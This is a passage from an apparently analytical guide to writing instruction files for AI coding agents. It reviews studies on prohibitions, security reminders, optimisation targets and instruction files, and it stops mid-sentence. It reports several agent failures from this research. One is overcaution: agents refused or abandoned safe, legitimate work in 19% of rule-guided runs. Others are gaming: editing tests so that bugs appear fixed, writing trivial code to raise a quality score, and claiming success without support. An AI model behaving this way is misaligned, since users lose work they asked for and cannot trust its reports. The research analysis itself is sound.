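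There is a duller explanation. Perhaps none of the rule files did much, and the run without rules was unlucky. By choosing tasks that the agent solves about half the time, the researchers also chose tasks whose results vary most from run to run. If each task has a 50% chance of success, the standard deviation of the pass rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{58}} \approx 6.6 \text{ percentage points.}$$

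It is about 9 points for the difference between two independent runs, so a gap of 13.8 points isn't very surprising. No individual comparison with the no-rule run was statistically significant. Random rules came closest, with a p-value of 0.077.

A second experiment gives more reason to suspect that the first experiment's no-rules score was low by chance. It varied the number of rules from 0 to 50 on what appear to be the same 58 tasks, and the agent passed 60.3% of them without any rules. Against that score, two of the first experiment's seven rule files would have done better, one would have tied and four would have done worse.

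Zhang and colleagues describe the 60.3% as the mean of three runs per task and attribute part of the difference to this averaging. But they count 19 conditions in the second experiment, and six rule counts with three random samples each account for 18 of them. That leaves room for only one run without rules, so the higher baseline is probably no more reliable than the lower one.

The paper's main evidence that rules help is that all seven rule files beat the no-rule run. But all seven comparisons use the same no-rule run, so one unlucky run would make every rule file look good. If all eight conditions were equally effective, the no-rule run would finish last about one time in eight, or 12.5%, ignoring ties. Treating the comparisons as independent would wrongly put that chance at $(1/2)^7$, or 0.8%. The result is therefore weak evidence for any benefit from rule files, let alone for priming.

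### Removing one rule at a time

Zhang and colleagues then wrote a set of 18 rules (five prohibitions and 13 directives) and tested it on 35 tasks. With all 18 rules, the agent passed 23 tasks (65.7%). They removed each rule in turn and reran the tasks. The table converts the effects from percentage points, as given in their appendix, to numbers of tasks.

| Rule removed | Kind | Tasks passed without it |
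|---|---|---|
| No unrelated refactoring or unnecessary features | Prohibition | 16 |
| No new dependencies | Prohibition | 20 |
| No changes to unrelated files | Prohibition | 21 |
| Make minimal changes; keep functions concise; use good names | Directives | 22 each |
| Read source files; run the tests; fix the causes of test failures; finish the changes; write clear code | Directives | 23 each |
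| Understand the full context | Directive | 24 |
| No unrequested type stubs, documentation or formatting; no changes to build or test configuration | Prohibitions | 24 each |
| Preserve backward compatibility | Directive | 26 |
| Handle edge cases | Directive | 27 |
| Read test files; follow the code style | Directives | 28 each |

Zhang and colleagues call a rule helpful if removing it lowered the pass rate by more than five percentage points, and harmful if removing it raised the pass rate by more than five points. The three helpful rules were all prohibitions, and the four harmful rules were all directives. Removing the rule against unrelated refactoring had the largest effect, lowering the pass rate by 20 points.

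With 35 tasks, five percentage points is less than two tasks. "No changes to unrelated files" counts as helpful because the agent passed 23 tasks with the rule and 21 without it. Only the refactoring rule had an individually significant effect (p = 0.016), and the researchers acknowledge that it would not survive a strict correction for testing 18 rules. A simple correction multiplies the p-value by 18, giving about 0.28.

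They rely on the split between prohibitions and directives instead. Only one of the 35 ways to pick three rules out of seven picks exactly the three prohibitions, so the chance of a perfect split is 1 in 35, or 0.029. This calculation leaves out the 11 rules with smaller effects. Two of those are prohibitions, which the agent did slightly better without, and another three are directives, which it did slightly worse without.

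The result also depends on the five-point threshold. With a threshold of seven points, the rule about unrelated files is excluded, and the chance of a perfect split among the remaining six rules is 1 in 15. With a threshold of ten, only one prohibition and three directives remain, and the chance is 1 in 4. A test that uses no threshold gives a p-value of about 0.13. Zhang and colleagues report all of this and call the pattern suggestive, although they present it more confidently in their title and abstract.

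Other results from the same study don't fit the pattern well. In each of five runs without any rules, the agent passed 24 to 26 of the same 35 tasks, slightly more than the 23 it passed with all 18 rules. If leaving out the refactoring rule were enough to make the agent fail seven more tasks, it should have done worse in the runs without rules too. Directives such as "handle edge cases" may have encouraged extra work, which the refactoring rule then limited. The rule would then be useful in a file full of directives but not necessarily on its own, though nobody has tested this explanation.

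The researchers also applied each rule alone to 17 tasks that the agent usually solved. "Do not install new dependencies" was among the three worst rules in that test, with four tasks failing, although it had the second-largest benefit in the removal test. About two of the 17 tasks failed when the researchers reran them without rules, so four failures may mean little. The researchers also compared sets of ten rules on 58 tasks. Rules about tools and process, such as the directive to investigate the root cause when tests fail, had the highest pass rate, 63.8%, compared with 60.3% for safety rules. The differences between these sets were not significant either.

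### Prohibitions and directives about the same thing

The 18 rules differ in subject as well as in form. The prohibitions mostly limit the size of the change, while many of the directives give the agent more to do. The directive "make minimal, targeted changes" means nearly the same as the prohibition "do not refactor unrelated code". The agent completed one fewer task without the directive and seven fewer without the prohibition, but this isn't a fair comparison of wording, because each rule was still in place when the researchers removed the other. A better experiment would test the same requirement in each form separately.

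The overlap makes the 20-point drop harder to explain. Without the refactoring rule, the agent still had the rules about minimal changes and unrelated files, and probably Anthropic's built-in instruction against refactoring, if the Claude Code version in the experiment included it. One might expect removing one of several similar rules to make little difference.

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by analogy with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. Designers sometimes add a bonus to speed up learning, and a badly chosen bonus teaches the wrong behaviour. But a bonus of the form

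$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Here $\Phi$ scores how promising a situation is, $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after a step, and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, so the program can't collect extra reward by taking a detour. Zhang and colleagues liken prohibitions to this harmless kind of bonus, because a prohibition matters only when the agent is about to go wrong. They liken directives to the harmful kind, because a directive such as "read test files" adds an activity whether or not the task needs it.

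The researchers acknowledge that this is only an analogy, because an instruction file contains no rewards. They also expected from the analogy that harmful rules would do more damage as they accumulated, but pass rates stayed roughly level up to 50 rules.

Their discussion of which rules will remain useful offers a better argument for prohibitions. Later models may learn good style and sensible testing habits from training, but training can't teach them that a particular team won't accept new packages. This argument doesn't depend on the pass rates. It applies equally to a directive such as "use our existing CSV writer", though, so it supports any rule about something the model has no way to know.

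### How developers come to add prohibitions

Developers often write a rule after something has gone wrong. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 people who had changed rule files in open-source projects. Seventy-seven gave correcting the AI's errors as a reason for changing their rules. Asked how they create rules, 48 said they add them only when the AI makes a mistake. Respondents could choose several answers to both questions.

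The 77.78% is a share of developers, and it concerns their reasons for changing rules. *The AGENTS.md Evidence-Based Authoring Guide* wrongly gives it as the share of corrections that consist of new prohibitions. The mistake is understandable, since the abstract by Cai and colleagues mentions the figure and the habit of adding prohibitions in the same sentence.

The closest figure to what the guide describes comes from project histories, in which Cai and colleagues classified the reasons for 504 changes to rules. They found that 32 changes (6.35%) corrected AI behaviour, and in 22 of those (68.75%) the developer added a rule instead of editing or deleting one. The figure may include more than prohibitions, because the researchers' definition of a correction also covers other fixes.

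In the survey, 77.78% of developers mention corrections, but only 6.35% of changes are corrections. Cai and colleagues suggest that developers remember corrections more vividly than routine updates. That may be true, but both figures could be accurate without this difference in memory. A developer who made one correction and fifteen routine additions would answer yes in the survey but contribute only one correction to the project history.

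Adding a rule seems to go along with better compliance. For rules about managing dependencies, projects complied in 33.33% of checks before a rule change and 98.15% afterwards. Across all 160 rules that the researchers could check automatically, compliance rose from 49.14% to 72.13%. But, as Cai and colleagues also note, a developer who writes "do not use this package" may well remove the package in the same commit, and the analysis can't distinguish that from the agent following the rule.

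Rules written after a failure can also turn out badly. Developers deleted rules on performance or security more often than they added or edited them. Cai and colleagues think instructions such as "write secure code" are too vague to follow, and recommend rules that name a specific situation and action.

A specific prohibition can still be too broad. Suppose an agent installed a large data-analysis library just to format some dates, and the developer responded by writing "never add dependencies". Later, the shop needs a payment provider's official client library. The agent must now either break the rule or write its own payment client, neither of which the developer wants.

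### Five fields for a prohibition

Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, propose a format that allows for such cases. They started from 461 recorded failures of coding agents, identified what went wrong in each, and merged the resulting rules into 15. Each rule has five fields:

- **When** describes the situation in which the rule applies.
- **DoNot** names the action to avoid.
- **Unless** gives the conditions under which the action is allowed after all.
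- **Instead** offers the smallest alternative that still lets the agent do its job.
- **ApplyAt** names the stage of work at which the agent should consult the rule.

A coding agent may "fix" a bug by changing the test that exposed it. When the task calls for a fix to the source code, the agent must not change what the test checks unless explicitly asked to correct the test. It should repair the source code and run the test again.

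Dai and Wang require that the agent be able to observe the triggering situation before it acts. A rule that applies "when you are about to edit the dependency file" would meet this requirement, but one that applies "when the change would cause maintenance problems" would not, because the agent can't see the problems yet. They also require that the rule offer a clear alternative and not interfere with legitimate work.

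In a test of the 15 rules, Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each of 100 tasks three times with the rules and three times without. None of the tasks had been used to write the rules. Each task had several ordinary steps and one deliberate trap, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. The rules were only text in the agent's context and did not block any action.

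With the rules, the share of runs that included at least one improper action, such as an edit outside the task or an unsupported claim of success, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. The share that avoided improper actions, handled the trap correctly and completed all the legitimate work rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The average cost per run rose by 2.5%.

But in 58 of the 300 runs with the rules (19.3%), the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work it could safely have done. It never did this without the rules. Reviewers credited the rules with preventing an improper action in 129 runs, but in 29 of those the agent also left some legitimate work undone. The exceptions and alternatives evidently did not stop the agent from being overcautious.

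The experiment used a smaller model, a single Python project and a trap in every task, so the benefits would probably be smaller in ordinary development. The reviewers could also tell which runs had the rules. Most importantly for someone writing a prohibition, Dai and Wang compared their rules only with no rules. A one-line version of each rule might have worked just as well, or might have caused more refusals. They also cite Zhang and colleagues as evidence that prohibitions consistently work better than directives, but those results don't support so strong a claim.

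The format is still useful for thinking through a prohibition, because filling in each field means answering a question that a short rule leaves to the agent.

### "Add no new dependencies" in the order export

Line 2 of the export brief, a rule invented for this example, forbids new dependencies. The table below expands the rule into Dai and Wang's five fields.

| Field | Rule for the export endpoint |
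|---|---|
| When | The export needs something that the shop's own code doesn't provide, such as writing a CSV or Excel file. |
| DoNot | Add a package, upgrade an existing one, or install anything globally. |
| Unless | The developer's request names the package. |
| Instead | Use Python's standard library or a package the project already lists. If neither is enough, complete the rest of the task and report which package is missing and why. |
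| ApplyAt | Before editing the dependency file or running an install command, and again when reviewing the finished change. |

The DoNot field has to define what counts as a new dependency. This version also forbids upgrades, which add no new package but can break other code. A developer might also want to mention services, because an export that needs a Redis server gives the shop something else to run and maintain, even if the Python package for Redis is already installed. In this brief, the separate ban on background jobs makes a Redis requirement less likely.

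Any exception to a rule against new dependencies should be something a reviewer can check. Zhang and colleagues' version of the rule allowed them when "absolutely necessary", which lets the agent decide what counts as necessary. An agent that has trouble writing Excel files could easily decide that it needs a library. Allowing only packages named in the request would leave much less room for dispute.

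Without the Instead field, an agent could obey the prohibition in ways the developer would dislike even more. An Excel workbook is a compressed archive of XML files, so an agent could avoid a new library by writing its own workbook generator, which the shop would then have to maintain. This is plausible because Ong and Vikati found that Claude Code often builds its own solution anyway. "Use the standard library" would even seem to encourage it. To rule this out, the developer can add that the agent should not write a substitute for a missing library.

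The instruction to complete the rest of the task addresses the refusals in Dai and Wang's experiment. If the user requests both CSV and Excel exports and the project has no Excel library, the agent should deliver the CSV export and report that the Excel export needs a package, rather than stopping altogether. Line 4 of the original brief treats memory in much the same way.

ApplyAt ties the rule to actions the agent can recognise. This might also help in long sessions, where prohibitions given at the start can lose some of their effect. The second check is there because an install command can change the lockfile, which records the exact version of every installed package, even if the agent doesn't edit it directly.

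In the brief itself, the developer doesn't need the field names. The same rule might read:

> Write the export with Python's standard library or packages the project already lists. Do not add, upgrade or globally install a package unless this request names it. If part of the export needs another package, finish the rest and tell me which one and why it's needed.

This is much longer than "add no new dependencies", which is probably enough for a plain CSV export, since Python's CSV module can handle the export by itself. The longer version is worth writing when the developer can foresee a legitimate exception, as with Excel, or when the rule will stay in an instruction file and apply to tasks nobody has thought of yet.

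## Telling the agent what to optimise for

A prohibition rules out some ways to build the order export but usually leaves several others. To choose among those, the agent needs to know what the developer values most. "Make it fast, secure and simple" helps only when one version is best in all three respects. If the fastest version is also the longest, the agent has to give up some speed or simplicity without knowing which matters more to the developer.

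### Choosing between two versions of the export

Suppose the agent could build the endpoint in two ways that both pass the tests. With made-up numbers, version A responds in 40 ms, needs a new library and takes 60 lines of code, while version B responds in 90 ms, needs no new library and takes 25 lines.

| What the developer wrote | How the versions compare | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| "Fast, secure and simple" | A is faster, B is shorter, and nobody has compared their security | Undecided |
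| "Latency first" | 40 ms beats 90 ms | A |
| "No new dependencies, then simplicity" | The library rules A out | B |
| "Anything below 100 ms is fast enough, then simplicity" | Both are fast enough, and 25 lines beats 60 | B |

"Latency first" is a ranking, like the priority pairs in ANCHOR. An agent that followed it strictly would still pick A if B took 41 ms, and would pick a 300-line version that took 39 ms over both. The ranking also doesn't tell the agent when to stop reducing latency. A threshold does, and the agent can then spend its remaining effort on keeping the code short. The drawback is that an option can lose by narrowly missing the threshold. If B took 101 ms, A would win under the last rule despite the library and the 35 extra lines.

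Weights avoid the edge. Let $L$ be the response time in milliseconds, $N$ the number of lines, and $\lambda$ the number of milliseconds the developer would give up to save one line. The version with the lower value of $L + \lambda N$ wins:

$$\text{A: } 40 + 60\lambda, \qquad \text{B: } 90 + 25\lambda.$$

B wins when $\lambda$ is greater than $50/35$, or about 1.43. Few developers could say whether a line of code is worth 1.43 ms to them, and the new library would need a weight as well. Weights suit a program that compares many finished versions, but an agent usually writes only one, so it needs a rule it can apply while deciding what to write.

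For most endpoints, a threshold is probably the best choice, provided the agent can measure it. The agent can test "below 100 ms for a customer with 500 orders, on the test server", but "below 100 ms" alone is too vague if one customer has 20 orders and another has a million. The developer may also need to add a sentence saying whether the goal takes priority over following the patterns in the existing code.

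An agent that isn't given a ranking of its goals will still choose between them. *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation* (2025) describes an example with Llama 3, an older model from Meta. The prompt cast the model as a senior architect and told it to keep the main logic separate from the database, but the model imported a database library directly into that logic. The paper suggests this happened because public code contains far more quick solutions than carefully layered ones, so the model falls back on the common pattern when clean architecture and performance conflict. This is a conjecture about training data based on a few runs, but it fits the Flask experiments, where agents with nothing to copy almost always wrote the most direct version.

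### Security reminders in 2025

Security is a good test of stated goals because researchers can attack the finished program and see whether the attack works. *BAXBENCH* (2025) introduced a benchmark that does this for 28 small backend applications, each requested in 14 web frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. Functional tests check that the application works, then exploits target an average of 3.3 types of weakness per application.

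The benchmark's calculator scenario shows how "secure" and "simple" can conflict. The application receives an arithmetic expression as text and returns the result. In most languages, the easy solution is to run the text as code, which lets an attacker run anything on the server. Secure solutions were 15.1% longer than exploitable ones in this scenario, compared with about 5% across the whole benchmark.

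The researchers compared three prompts. One contained no security reminder, another told the model to follow security best practices, and a third named the weaknesses in the scenario and explained how to avoid them. They used the third to estimate the most that prompting could achieve, but call it unrealistic because a developer can rarely foresee every weakness.

The table gives results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 351 of the tasks, both alone and as a coding agent in OpenHands.

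| Security reminder | Model alone: works | Model alone: works and is secure | Agent: works | Agent: works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 32.9% | 59.5% | 31.8% |
| General | 45.5% | 34.5% | 47.7% | 35.1% |
| Names the weaknesses | 41.0% | 35.4% | 45.9% | 39.0% |

With the weaknesses named, the share of tasks in which the agent wrote a working but exploitable application fell from 27.7% to 6.9%. The share with a working and secure application rose by 7.2 points, while the share with any working application fell by 13.6 points. On balance, only about a third of the reduction came from applications becoming secure, and the rest came from applications no longer working.

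With the general reminder, the share of secure applications rose by 3.3 points, but the share of working ones fell by 11.8 points. Both reminders would have looked successful to anyone who counted only exploitable programs.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better. The three in the study (OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and DeepSeek-R1) improved considerably with just the general reminder, and they lost much less functionality when the prompt named the weaknesses. In a few scenarios, such as the forum, a reminder turned mostly insecure solutions into mostly secure ones. The models could evidently write the secure version but had not treated security as part of the task.

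### Security reminders in 2026

Those scores are now out of date. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites BaxBench's published results for Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote a working and secure application in 56.1% of tasks without a security reminder and in 68.6% when the prompt named the weaknesses. Farinha also ran the 28 scenarios, using single calls to Opus 4.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7.

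He didn't test the general reminder, so his runs can't show whether it still reduces the number of working applications as much with newer models. Instead, he tested his own tool, which matches the text of the task to a security manual he wrote and gives the model the requirements that seem to apply. Unlike the reminder that names the weaknesses, the tool contains no information about the exploits.

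Each cell below gives the number of applications that worked, followed by the number that worked and resisted every exploit, out of 28.

| Run | No reminder | Weaknesses named | Requirements from the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, FastAPI | 26 / 17 | 27 / 23 | 21 / 18 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, FastAPI | 23 / 16 | 22 / 20 | 18 / 15 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, Flask | 24 / 18 | 18 / 15 | 19 / 16 |
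| Total, out of 84 | 73 / 51 | 67 / 58 | 58 / 49 |

When the weaknesses were named, Opus 4.5's count of working applications rose by one, and its count of applications that were both working and secure rose by six. Claude Code with Flask did worse on both counts when given the same kind of reminder. Farinha made one attempt per task, so differences of a few applications could easily be chance. The totals still look better than the 2025 results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lost more working applications for a similar gain in secure ones.

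The requirements from the manual produced a less useful improvement. The secure share of working applications rose from 70% to 84%, but fewer applications worked, so the number that were both working and secure fell from 51 to 49. The requirements had a larger effect on DualGauge, a benchmark of shorter Python tasks. Out of 59 solutions, the number that passed every security test rose from 26 to 46, but the number that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed both rose from 12 to 18, which isn't a statistically significant difference (p = 0.109).

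With the manual's requirements, Opus 4.5 failed six tasks that it had passed without them. Farinha traced two of the failures to ordinary programming errors and the other four to code that was stricter than the task required. One application would not start because the benchmark's secret key had only 11 characters, and another rejected the test password `pass1` as too short.

A developer might welcome both checks in a new system, but in an existing one the same strictness could break every program that already sends short passwords. When Farinha changed the test values to follow published standards, the results for the manual's requirements were within one application of those for the named weaknesses in each Claude Code run. He designed that comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the table.

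Other work supports being specific. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested BRACE, a method in which a language model analyses the task's risks and the guidance then addresses them. On BaxBench, BRACE balanced security and functionality better than plain security instructions did, especially in Go, although slightly fewer applications worked.

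Specific hints are less effective in large repositories. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on code quality, cites SusVibes, a benchmark built from real projects. Most of the working solutions agents wrote for it were insecure, even when the request hinted at the vulnerability.

Newer models still write insecure code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) includes 52 scenarios in which all six tested models wrote working code at every task size. GPT-5.6 Sol's working code was insecure in 23.1% of them when the task was a single function, and in 42.3% when it was a whole repository. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share stayed near 25%.

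For the order export, a developer can do better than "make it secure" without knowing every weakness. An invented version might read:

> Check that the signed-in user is allowed to see this customer's orders. Pass the customer number to the database as a parameter, never as part of the query text. Escape cells that begin with `=` so that a spreadsheet won't run them as formulas.

The last sentence is the sort of thing a general reminder could easily miss, because the danger appears only when someone opens the file.

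### Code quality as the goal

Instructions such as "Keep it simple" and "write clean, maintainable code" have done less well in experiments than specific security reminders. Kadam compared ten techniques for improving code, including adding quality instructions to the prompt, on four models at equal computing budgets. With a single call to the model, these instructions increased the number of maintainability issues in every model's code, as counted by a static analyser (a program that flags likely problems without running the code). The code's complexity and its scores from language-model judges barely changed.

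Generating several solutions and selecting the best one made better use of the same computing budget than prompting, planning or self-revision. It matched or beat them in nearly every comparison on measures that the selection did not optimise. The selection program weighted the analyser's findings, so weights are useful for choosing between solutions.

Kadam made these comparisons mainly on self-contained programs. A brief for an agent in an existing repository can be far more specific than "write good code" and might work better. The result is still a reason not to expect much from a general request for quality.

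Quality guidance may help most with the first version of a program. Kadam describes SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs while researchers measure verbosity and structural decay. Explicit quality guidance lowered both at the start "without affecting degradation rates". After enough extensions, a guided agent's code could therefore become as bad as an unguided agent's code was earlier. A developer who cares about simplicity would need to check the code after each extension, or state a limit that the agent can measure.

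Ghimire and Damian cite a more pessimistic finding from *AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026): more capable models write more bloated and coupled code, and detailed prompting does not prevent this. Coupled code has parts that depend heavily on each other, which makes any one part harder to change. If the claim holds generally, writing "simplicity first" in a brief may be a waste of time.

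Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby first gave 90 competitive programming problems to five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and two sizes of Qwen3-Coder. They counted code smells, which are structural features such as overlong methods that suggest a design problem. The larger Qwen model tended to put complex logic into one long method. In a second experiment, they had MetaGPT, a system of cooperating agents, build whole applications from product requirements. The amount of code almost perfectly predicted how far the architecture had deteriorated, and more detailed requirements did not help.

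The first experiment's detailed prompt contains little about simplicity. According to the paper, it sets coding standards and asks for best practices, but the printed version mostly covers the output format. It requires a single block of runnable code, fixes the input and output types, and supplies a method for the solution. It doesn't ask for short methods, few branches or little coupling. All the code must fit the supplied template, with the core logic inside that one method, which could well encourage long methods.

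The experiment therefore shows that a detailed prompt about format doesn't prevent bloat, but it doesn't test a request such as "prefer the shortest version that meets the requirements." The researchers' counting method may also have affected the results, because one of the main measures in the first experiment was the number of smells per solution, and longer programs have more places for a smell to occur.

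Newer results on capability and quality are also mixed. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) finds that models with higher pass rates write longer and more complex code on average. But solutions that passed the tests scored better on maintainability than those that failed, so some of the extra length may be necessary for a complete solution. Across thirteen current models, Kadam found that maintainability rose with capability. These studies use different tasks and definitions of quality, so neither shows whether the next model will write simpler code.

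### Speed and energy

There is less evidence on speed. Kadam found that maintainability and security rose with capability across the thirteen models, but efficiency did not. A developer who needs a fast endpoint therefore can't count on a more capable model to provide one unasked, though this finding doesn't show that asking works.

Kadam also compared 66 published techniques for improving code on one model, Gemma 4 31B. They included techniques for speed, security and maintainability, and only some were prompts. By point estimate, 51 improved their target over a single attempt. But only one was clearly better than generating several solutions and selecting the best, about as many as chance would produce, and 22 were clearly worse. Much of a technique's apparent benefit could therefore come from making more attempts.

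In about half the cases, the techniques for speed reduced running time without reducing the number of processor instructions. Some of those gains may be real, since a program can run faster by waiting less for memory. Others may be noise, because running time also depends on what else the machine is doing. An agent told "latency first" faces the same problem. If it times Version A and Version B only once each, a busy moment on the server could determine which one it chooses.

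The evidence on energy use is too thin to support any advice. Kadam's experiments don't measure it, and Ali and colleagues, in a review Kadam cites, call the evidence on the energy efficiency of generated code "limited and highly heterogeneous". Running time isn't a safe substitute, because a program that uses eight processor cores may finish in half the time but consume more energy overall. A developer who writes "minimise energy use" should at least give the agent a way to measure it.

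### When the agent takes the target literally

An agent given a target may pursue it literally and sacrifice something the developer never thought to mention. One of the Llama 3 runs in *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation* is a crude example. The prompt described a system with latency, and the model replaced the database connection with `time.sleep(2)`, a two-second pause, which left the program with latency but no database. Latency was part of the scenario, not something to optimise, so this shows an overly literal reading more than single-minded optimisation.

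The application that refused to start with a short secret key is closer to the problem developers should worry about. An application is very hard to exploit if it accepts no input. In Farinha's runs with Opus 4.5, the security tests could not finish for 10 of the 28 applications when the agent was given the manual's requirements, compared with 5 when it was given no reminder. Farinha attributes the increase to applications refusing the inputs that the exploits need.

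Automated targets can lead to the same failure. In the studies Kadam reviewed, models produced fixes that passed an analyser's checks but did not satisfy human reviewers, and some models trained on a single quality score learned to write trivial code. In Kadam's own experiment, repeated feedback from an analyser reduced the number of issues it reported, but a language model judging the code gave lower ratings to the output of all four models tested.

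The usual reply is to set floors, which are minimum requirements on the other qualities that the agent must meet before it optimises anything. Suppose there is also a Version C of the export. It responds in 35 ms, needs no library and takes 20 lines, because it skips the check that the user may see this customer's orders. Version C would win under all three workable rules in the table of versions, and it would pass the tests, which check only that the right orders come back. A floor removes it:

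> Every request must go through the existing permission check, and all existing tests must still pass. Within those limits, anything below 100 ms for 500 orders is fast enough. After that, prefer the shorter code.

Kadam's review gives floors some support. Analyser feedback mostly preserved correctness when a test or similar check rejected changes that broke the program. But such a check protects only what it covers: in Kadam's experiment, the analyser technique's code had to pass public tests, and its success rate on one benchmark, HumanEval+, still fell by up to 9.94 percentage points. The loss may not be typical, because HumanEval+ is probably in the models' training data, and no technique measurably changed correctness in programming contests held after the models' training ended.

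The export's permission check should therefore have its own test, in which a user asks for someone else's orders and gets none. Without that test, the agent could break the permission check by mistake and still report that everything passes.

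## Whether general instruction files help agents finish tasks

Goals and prohibitions steer particular decisions, but most of the text in instruction files describes the project, lists the commands for building and testing it, and explains where things are. Almost two thirds of the rules that Zhang and colleagues collected were project-specific context. Developers include this information in the hope that agents will solve more tasks, or solve them with less effort.

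Several experiments in 2026 ran agents on the same tasks with and without a general instruction file. They found that the file had little or no effect on success for leading models. Their results conflict on whether a file raises or lowers cost.

### The largest comparison

Gloaguen and colleagues, from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, tested four agents on two sets of tasks. The first, SWE-bench Lite, has 300 bug reports from popular Python projects. These projects have no instruction files, so the researchers had language models generate them, following the harness makers' recommendations. They built the second set, CTXBENCH, from 138 past changes to 12 less popular Python repositories whose developers had written instruction files. On this set, the researchers could compare how agents did with the developers' file, a generated file and no file.

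Language models also wrote the CTXBENCH tasks. They turned each past change into a description of the bug or feature, then wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed on the changed code. The researchers checked all the tasks and loosened the tests in 25 of them, for example where a test required one exact error message.

Generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on CTXBENCH. Neither drop is statistically significant, but the files raised costs by 20% and 23%, respectively. The developers' own files raised success on CTXBENCH by 2.4 points, which isn't significant either (p = 0.21), and made runs significantly more expensive. The table converts the CTXBENCH percentages into tasks solved.

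| Harness and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 101 | 90 | 97 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 90 | 94 | 94 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 75 | 70 | 77 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 63 | 65 | 74 |
| Total, out of 552 | 329 | 319 | 342 |

The agents solved 13 more tasks with the developers' files than with no file, and 11 of those came from Qwen3-30B-Coder, the weakest model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with no file. Each success rate has a standard error of about four points, so the differences between models could be noise.

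The p-value of 0.21 implies that the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about six, so they don't show that the developers' files had no effect. A six-point gain could easily justify a higher cost per run.

Agents scored about 4 points higher with the developers' files than with the generated ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). This is one of three comparisons on the same tasks, so the evidence is only moderate, but it fits the researchers' view that developers write down things an agent would not find by reading the repository.

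### Stronger claims in an earlier version

Many accounts of this study rely on an earlier version, in which the benchmark was called AGENTBENCH. In that version, generated files lowered success by about 3% on average and files written by developers raised it by about 4%. The researchers called both effects marginal. InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding* reported both figures in March 2026 and stated in its summary that the files "may often hinder AI coding agents".

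In the version for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the researchers summarised the result as "no improvement" in task success and advised people to write only minimal requirements. In the current version, they conclude that instruction files do not generally improve success but are useful for specifying non-standard coding practices. Anyone who writes a file to improve performance should test whether it does.

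*The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (October 2026) still cites the study as showing that instruction files generally reduced success rates. The current results support the claim about cost but not the one about success.

### What the agents did with the files

The agents did not ignore the files. When a file mentioned uv, a Python package manager, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. Part of this gap exists because developers are more likely to mention uv if their project uses it. But agents also used such tools more when they had an instruction file than when they had none.

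With a file, agents ran more tests, searched more, and read and wrote more files. They also spent more effort on reasoning. GPT-5.2 generated 22% more reasoning tokens on SWE-bench Lite with a generated file, and 20% more on the new benchmark with the developers' file. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and that their providers charge for.)

To find out which instructions were responsible, the researchers had a language model delete one topic at a time from the generated files, then reran GPT-5.2 on both benchmarks.

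| Deleted from the file | CTXBENCH: success | CTXBENCH: cost per task | SWE-bench Lite: success | SWE-bench Lite: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.1% | $0.47 | 54.4% | $0.33 |
| Testing | 66.7% | $0.37 | 57.7% | $0.28 |
| Overview of the code | 62.3% | $0.40 | 54.2% | $0.30 |
| Setup and tools | 63.8% | $0.48 | 53.7% | $0.27 |

Deleting the testing instructions cut costs by 21% on CTXBENCH and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, both significant reductions. Deleting the section on setup and tools cut costs significantly only on SWE-bench Lite. No deletion significantly affected success.

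Eight of the 12 files written by developers had an overview, as did nearly all the files generated by three of the four models. Overviews are meant to help agents reach the relevant code sooner, but instruction files did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps agents took before first opening or editing a file that the original developers had changed. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps when it had instruction files, because it searched for them and read them, sometimes repeatedly, although the harness had already loaded them.

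Overviews may still help in some way other than speed. GPT-5.2 solved eight fewer CTXBENCH tasks after the researchers deleted the overview, though this could be chance (p = 0.15). On SWE-bench Lite, the same deletion made almost no difference.

File length had no clear relationship with success or cost. Long and short files came from different repositories, so this comparison is less reliable than the deletions. McMillan (2026) varied the length directly in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*. Across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, there was no detectable difference between 500-line files and files as short as 25 lines in how often the agent followed one simple instruction about annotating its code.

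Shortening a file may therefore save little if the agent still has to do the same work. "Run the full test suite after every edit" is only eight words, but an agent that obeys it could spend most of its time running tests.

### Information the agent can find for itself

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that generated files mostly repeat existing documentation. To test this, they generated the files and then deleted the documentation, including every Markdown file, the example code and the `docs` folder. With the documentation gone, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. They left Claude Code out of this test because of its cost.

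Generated files thus contained useful information, but agents could usually get it elsewhere. Many less popular repositories have little documentation, which the researchers suggest may explain why some developers see an improvement after adding a file.

Information that an agent could work out may still be worth including if working it out is slow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about commands. Loading a short repository-specific command uses a little context in every session, but it can save the agent several failed attempts. A description of the folder structure saves much less, because the agent can list the folders in one step.

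An instruction file for the online shop might contain these invented lines:

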